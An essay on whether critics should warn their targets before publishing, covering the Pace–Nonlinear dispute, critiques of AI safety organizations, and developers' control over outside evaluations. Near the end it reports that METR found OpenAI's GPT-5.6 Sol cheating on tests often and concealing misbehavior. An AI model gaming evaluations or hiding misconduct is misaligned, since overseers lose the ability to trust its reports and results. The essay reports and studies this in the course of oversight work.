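Habryka had challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask experienced investigative reporters whether such demands were realistic. They wrote the hypothetical together, without names, and recorded their opposite predictions in advance. The three journalists who answered were Katie Herzog and Jesse Singal, who host the podcast that employs TracingWoodgrains, and Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic*.

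Herzog said she would delay, and that accuracy came first with or without a legal threat. Singal called it a tricky situation and thought it depended on whether the group could back up its denials. He would press them on specifics, which they should be able to document fairly quickly, but he wouldn't let them hold up the story indefinitely. Lewis mostly criticized the promise to the sources. She would warn a source once she had decided to publish, but would be very wary of agreeing to a date in advance, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done". She thought giving the target more time to reply was a judgment call, since some targets use that time to break the story themselves.

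TracingWoodgrains summarized this as all three disagreeing with Lightcone's decision. Habryka and Raemon, who works for him, objected to that summary. Their objection has some force, because only Herzog plainly said to delay. But Chana Messinger, a manager on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, pointed out that Lewis's "judgment call" concerned the right of reply, while the complaint against Pace was about verifying claims. Lewis was firm about verification and said she wouldn't let a deadline push her into publishing a story she wasn't happy with. Three answers to a simplified story, two of them from TracingWoodgrains's employers, can't show what journalists in general think. They do suggest that Lightcone's fixed date, which it treated as a reason not to wait, was itself a mistake.

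The hypothetical left out Pace's plan to pay his sources. He disclosed in the post that he would give Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own funds after publishing, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. Most mainstream American newspapers forbid paying sources, because money can give a source a reason to exaggerate and make the reporter less objective. Alice and Chloe had been telling their stories long before Pace was involved, so the money can't be why they first made the allegations. But his notes show that he was already considering a "whistleblower payout" on 3 April, before most of the investigation, and it isn't clear when he first mentioned it to them.

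### Kaufman's verdict

Kaufman had proposed a norm in March, but he didn't think Pace had broken it. He wrote on 20 December that it was a matter of politeness, for critics on neutral or better terms with an organization, and never applied to allegations of mistreatment. The question here was how someone who repeats other people's accusations makes sure the accusations are true.

He thought Pace should have waited. Pace was still learning of errors in the final hours, including one he felt he had no time to fix, so he should have expected that others remained. Two days before publication, he had told Nonlinear that he expected it could prove a number of its claims and that he now considered Alice's reports less reliable. Nonlinear's founders were also traveling for part of the three days. A commenter answered that Pace's remark about Nonlinear's claims meant little, because he would have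 said much the same after a longer delay. That is fair, since no investigator can expect every detail of a long post to survive. But Pace had also lost some confidence in Alice, a main source, and that was a good reason to check more before publishing.

Kaufman's advice also addresses the worry about endless delay. A critic can ask for evidence on the few claims the target considers most clearly wrong, and agree on a deadline. If the target produces nothing good within a few days, the critic can assume it is bluffing. If the critic adds accusations late, as Pace did, the critic should extend the deadline. Another commenter, in *Places I think people messed up and where improvement is needed*, would have given Nonlinear exactly one week and promised to read what it sent before deciding whether to edit.

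That seems right for this case. The sources' fear was a good reason to keep the investigation secret and to refuse an open-ended delay, but a much weaker reason to refuse one fixed week that Alice and Chloe would have known about, especially as Pace could have published at once if anyone had tried to pressure them. If even a week was too risky, he could have published on time with only what Nonlinear had confirmed or he had documents for. At the time, though, many readers sided with Lightcone, and in a forum poll a plurality agreed with the decision not to delay.

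### Was it wrong to threaten to sue?

Nonlinear's threat created much of that support. In a widely noticed comment, one user called the threat completely unacceptable and said they had lost about 98% of their sympathy for Nonlinear because of it. But the threat can't be why Lightcone first refused to wait, because by Kaufman's timeline, Nonlinear made it only after Lightcone had insisted on going ahead.

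Woods says Nonlinear threatened to sue only if Pace published without giving it time to present evidence. In its email, Nonlinear asked more than once, in bold type, for a week. But it also wrote "if published as is we intend to pursue legal action for libel", and the threat covered Pace personally as well as Lightcone. Woods says "as is" meant immediately, before Pace had seen the evidence. Habryka understood it to mean without changes, as did at least one commenter with no stake in the dispute. Both readings fit the text. Nonlinear could easily have removed the doubt by saying it would accept whatever Pace published after reviewing its evidence.

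The larger disagreement is about whether people on these forums should ever threaten defamation suits. One opponent estimated that defending a suit in the United States costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars before trial. Defendants usually can't recover that money even if they win, so a rich plaintiff can punish a critic with a bad case. Pace said he couldn't afford to defend a suit himself. He thought that if the community tolerated such suits, it might hear credible accusations only from people whose teams would pay for their defense, and he put the number of such teams at close to one.

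TracingWoodgrains replied that people who dislike defamation suits should dislike defamation more, and that a court is a legitimate last resort for someone about to suffer serious harm from false claims. Attributing an accusation to a source, or admitting uncertainty about it, doesn't generally protect a publisher under American law. TracingWoodgrains also endorsed the idea that a threat to sue is a kind of bet, in which the target stakes time and money on being right. Jason, the attorney, disagreed, because a threat takes ten seconds to type and many people who make one never intend to follow through. He thought a threat was acceptable only if the person making it had reasonable grounds, in fact, in law and under the community's norms, for seeing the case through. He declined to say whether Nonlinear had met that standard. He also thought that critics acting for an employer should generally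 not be sued personally.

Kaufman was reluctant to defend the threat. He feared that if people wrote only what they could defend in court, many true accusations of abuse would never appear, because abuse is often hard to prove. But he thought defamation law was useful when it made people check damaging claims before repeating them, and he thought Nonlinear had used it for that purpose. He concluded that Nonlinear wasn't wrong to make the threat, though he wouldn't have made it himself. His conclusion depends on Woods's reading of the email. If the threat would still have applied after Pace had weighed the evidence, it is much harder to justify, because it would have given Nonlinear something close to a veto.

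### What happened afterwards

Nonlinear didn't carry out the threat. According to a forum user, it said in the appendix to its rebuttal that it had decided not to sue. Jason suggested private arbitration, since the two organizations were of similar weight, while TracingWoodgrains wanted Lightcone to retract the post and apologize.

Pace wrote in September that he was not committing to engage substantially with a reply from Nonlinear. After the rebuttal appeared, he said he was investigating the two or three claims in it that most contradicted his post, and would publish the results and correct any mistakes. He would discuss whether he should have acted differently only after that. Nonlinear asked him to check its evidence before publishing this time, and offered to agree on deadlines. As of April 2026, his comment promising the investigation's results was still his latest on the EA Forum,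 though he may have followed up elsewhere.

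## Do critics of AI safety organizations owe them a warning?

Kaufman's norm for criticism within effective altruism makes most sense when critic and target want roughly the same thing, the target will answer honestly, and the target can't do the critic much harm. All three conditions are less likely to hold in AI safety, because the field includes both nonprofits with a dozen researchers and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most powerful AI models and employ teams to make them safe. Vaintrob uses McDonald's as an example of a target that critics needn't contact. Someone who thinks McDonald's shouldn't serve meat doesn't share its basic values and owes it no preview. An AI safety nonprofit clearly isn't that kind of target, but a large AI developer may be, at least in part.

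### Nonprofits and the people who fund them

Critics of a small safety nonprofit usually share its goal of making AI go well but think it is doing a poor job, so showing it a draft so it can correct a mistake serves both sides. Organizations vary more in whether they act in good faith, though a critic can often judge this from how an organization treated earlier critics. A shared goal and good faith both generally favor a warning.

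An organization's power to punish critics is harder to judge, because a nonprofit that could do little harm by itself may have powerful friends. Redwood Research, founded in 2021 to do technical research on AI safety, had about 10 researchers in early 2023. Open Philanthropy had provided $20 million of the roughly $21 million it had received. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to one of the funder's grantmakers. Redwood also ran Constellation, an office shared by staff from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, CEA and several other organizations. If a critic had sent Redwood a draft, Redwood could properly have asked its board for advice, and the critic's own funder might then have read it.

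Pace came across this kind of fear while investigating Nonlinear. Four people gave him useful information only on condition that he keep it from CEA's Community Health team, and some of them expected that sharing any information would hurt their chances of getting funding. Four people is a small number, and Pace himself had a low opinion of the team, but their condition is striking because the team is supposed to help people with complaints about others in the movement.

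Kaufman's exception for fear of retaliation should therefore apply broadly here. A critic may trust a nonprofit's staff completely and still not want to send them a draft, because it could easily be forwarded to the few people who fund and hire in the field. Established researchers with several job offers can probably accept that risk, but a junior researcher who depends on grants may not be able to.

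### Three critiques that went to their targets first

A pseudonym removes some of the danger. In 2023 two authors writing as Omega, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, began publishing evaluations of large AI safety organizations. They thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, but they still sent each target a draft. Their second target, Conjecture, fits neither of the usual categories. It is a for-profit safety startup in London with at least 22 employees and about $10 million from investors.

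In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, also consulted the authors before publishing a long critique of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They had released a forecasting model to show that the date was plausible.

| Target | What it saw beforehand | What changed before publication | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, March 2023 | A draft | Omega made corrections and noted that Redwood disputed one statement. | Omega invited it to comment under the post. |
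| Conjecture, June 2023 | A draft | Omega softened the tone, especially about the chief executive, and cut some private details. | Omega printed it in full inside the post. |
| AI 2027's authors, June 2025 | The article, which one of them checked for factual errors | The author who checked it agreed to several changes in the model's write-up. | They commented online, and titotal added a link. |

None of the critics recorded in the post how many days the target had.

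Redwood previewed Omega's critique, but the published version still had plenty of errors. A commenter pointed out that Omega was wrong to say Redwood had received much more funding than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy supported, since OpenAI had received $30 million while it was still a nonprofit. Omega also withdrew a complaint about unwanted flirting after the person who had raised it said it hadn't happened at Constellation. Redwood was unlikely to catch that mistake, but Omega could have caught it by showing its source the exact wording.

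The most useful correction came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood. Omega had criticized Redwood's project to train a language model to almost never describe someone getting hurt. Steinhardt thought Redwood had picked a good problem but had taken several months to make a decision that should have taken one or two, partly because it didn't know the existing research. Omega replied that it had never meant to criticize the choice of problem, and updated the post. The episode suggests that critics should sometimes send a draft to a knowledgeable third party as well as to the target.

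In its reply, Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece", declined to answer point by point, and asked Omega to rewrite the post as questions and answers. It conceded that its research output had been weak, which was one of Omega's main charges. It also said that Omega had drawn most of the material from a confidential discussion with funders. Omega answered that more than 90% of the post rested on public information and its own impressions.

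Conjecture had a better complaint about the passages that relied on confidential sources. Omega wrote that the company had misrepresented itself to funders and to people in government, but said it couldn't give details without exposing its sources, so Conjecture couldn't identify the conversations it needed to rebut. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a forum post responding to the series, appealed to the "right to face one's accuser" and called anonymous accusations of this kind an obvious opportunity for abuse. That objection is weak against Omega's criticism of published research, which readers can check whoever wrote it, but much stronger against unspecified charges of dishonesty. Sending the target a draft does little to address it.

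The AI 2027 exchange was friendlier. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, praised titotal for letting the original authors critique the critique, among other things. Two of those authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, thanked titotal in an early comment but wrote that the objections didn't significantly change their overall median forecast, though Lifland later added that they might.

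The forecasters took months to answer in full. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* still rejects most of the objections, but the forecasters had paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Their model predicts when AI will do all the coding work of a top company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. Fixing all the problems the two critics had identified, and a few the forecasters found themselves, moved the median date in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of AI doing this by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting the mistakes that titotal had directly identified accounted for nine months of the delay.

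This complicates Kaufman's case for publishing a reply alongside the post. Readers who saw only the critique and the first reply would have underestimated how much the model had to change, and an extra week's notice probably wouldn't have helped. Readers can learn from a prompt reply what the target disputes, but on a technical question the target may be mistaken.

### What a mistaken critique costs

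Answering a bad critique takes a small safety group's researchers away from their research. Omega gave this as one reason for choosing to critique large organizations, which could reply using a small fraction of their resources. A critique can also turn away recruits. One commenter worried that an inexperienced job seeker would read the Conjecture post and not apply, and thought outsiders should meet a very high standard of evidence before giving advice such as "freeze junior hiring". Steinhardt feared that judging Redwood by its early results would make any ambitious research program look bad.

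Another commenter disputed the high standard of evidence. They argued that nobody would call it irresponsible to write, without evidence, that Conjecture was a great place doing great work, so it was odd to demand so much more from someone who advised against working there. The first commenter largely came to agree, though not with Omega's wording.

The argument for blunt public criticism is also strong when organizations say they are reducing the risk of catastrophe. People give them money and years of work on trust, and the results are hard to measure. Omega calculated that $10 million pays for about 33 years of one person's work, even at a generous $300,000 a year. It also noted that most criticism of safety organizations happened in private conversations, which junior people rarely heard. If critics soften their posts to avoid conflict, newcomers will keep choosing employers by reputation,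 without hearing the criticisms that insiders already know.

Warning Conjecture made Omega's post gentler, but Omega still advised people to prefer most other safety organizations, and advised funders to hold back until Conjecture had addressed Omega's concerns. This is encouraging for anyone who wants criticism to be both accurate and candid, as long as the critic decides which changes to accept. The evidence is limited, though, because a critic who sent a draft and then gave up would have left no post to examine.

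### How large developers differ

When the target is a large developer, it matters who receives the draft. A safety researcher there may share the critic's goals, but a press officer or lawyer has a duty to protect the company. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes an unnamed AI safety leader who saw a growing split between OpenAI's government affairs team and its research organization. Some critics also reject the company's central aim. Omega considered OpenAI extremely harmful, and Conjecture complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to. Such critics are fairly similar to Vaintrob's critic of McDonald's.

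Kaufman's concern for overworked staff hardly applies either. A large developer has people whose job is to answer criticism, and journalists will usually report their reply even if it comes a few days late.

Developers also have more power to punish critics. TechCrunch, citing NBC News, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent broad subpoenas to Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, and six other nonprofits that had criticized the company. OpenAI asked for their communications about Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who was suing the company. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said opposition to the company's restructuring had raised questions about who was funding the critics and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, so OpenAI had some reason to ask. But answering a broad subpoena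 is expensive for a small nonprofit, whatever the motive behind it.

All seven had already criticized OpenAI in public, so publishing without notice wouldn't have protected them. A week's notice adds little risk for an outside critic who relies on public documents, but much more for an employee or for a researcher who needs the company's permission to study its models.

Critics still have good reason to ask developers questions, because much of the important evidence is inside the companies and a critic who doesn't ask may be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed that argument and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it.

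According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about the report. It still received a negative verdict. The reviewers tried to mark every conclusion that depended on evidence readers couldn't see, and METR also published a revised version with an appendix explaining the differences. Elizabeth had asked EA organizations for similar cooperation when she asked them to answer questions before the critic had finished writing. A forum user with no standing arrangement could hardly expect as much from Anthropic.

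### When the developer can block the text

METR has worked with OpenAI on quite different terms. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and noted at the top that the post had required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR put the same notice on its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In return, OpenAI gave the evaluators access that no outsider could get. They used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, read the model's raw reasoning, and learned about incidents inside the company. Their report was unflattering. They caught the model cheating on tests more often than any other public model they had evaluated with the same setup. Their estimate of the length of task it could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours, if they counted cheating as failure, to more than 270 hours, if they counted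 it as success. They also reported that the model had concealed misbehavior.

In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said the review had not led it to change any conclusions or the tone. METR thought such checks were reasonable, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

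That is a right of approval, even if OpenAI used it lightly. A company that can block a conclusion, unlike a target that only gets a warning, can keep readers from learning that the evaluator reached it. METR's assurance covers the reports it published, and readers have to trust METR to speak up, as far as its contract allows, if OpenAI ever goes further.

Evaluators may accept the bargain because they have few other ways to get access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization takes no payment for this work, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. METR produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports it lists in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. A critic who works only from public information gets none of this access, and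 so has no reason to give a developer the same control over the text.

### Employees and former employees

An insider may have signed away the right to criticize the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever disparaging it and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, left without signing. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI apologized, said it wouldn't take back anyone's equity, and released former employees from these promises unless the promises were mutual.

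If a former employee bound by a non-disparagement agreement sends the company a draft of their criticism, the company gets written proof of an intended breach while it can still threaten to sue or withhold money. If the agreement is also secret, the critic can't tell readers why they gave no warning. It would be unreasonable to ask these critics to warn the company or publicly justify not doing so.

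Some insiders now have more legal protection. California's SB 53, which Encode had supported, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they protect people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

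A safety researcher in California is fairly well protected when telling a manager about a catastrophic danger, but much less so when sending the same manager a draft for LessWrong, because SB 53 doesn't list the public among the permitted recipients. The law also doesn't protect someone leaving a ten-person nonprofit that trains no frontier models, even if that person's next job depends on the same few funders.
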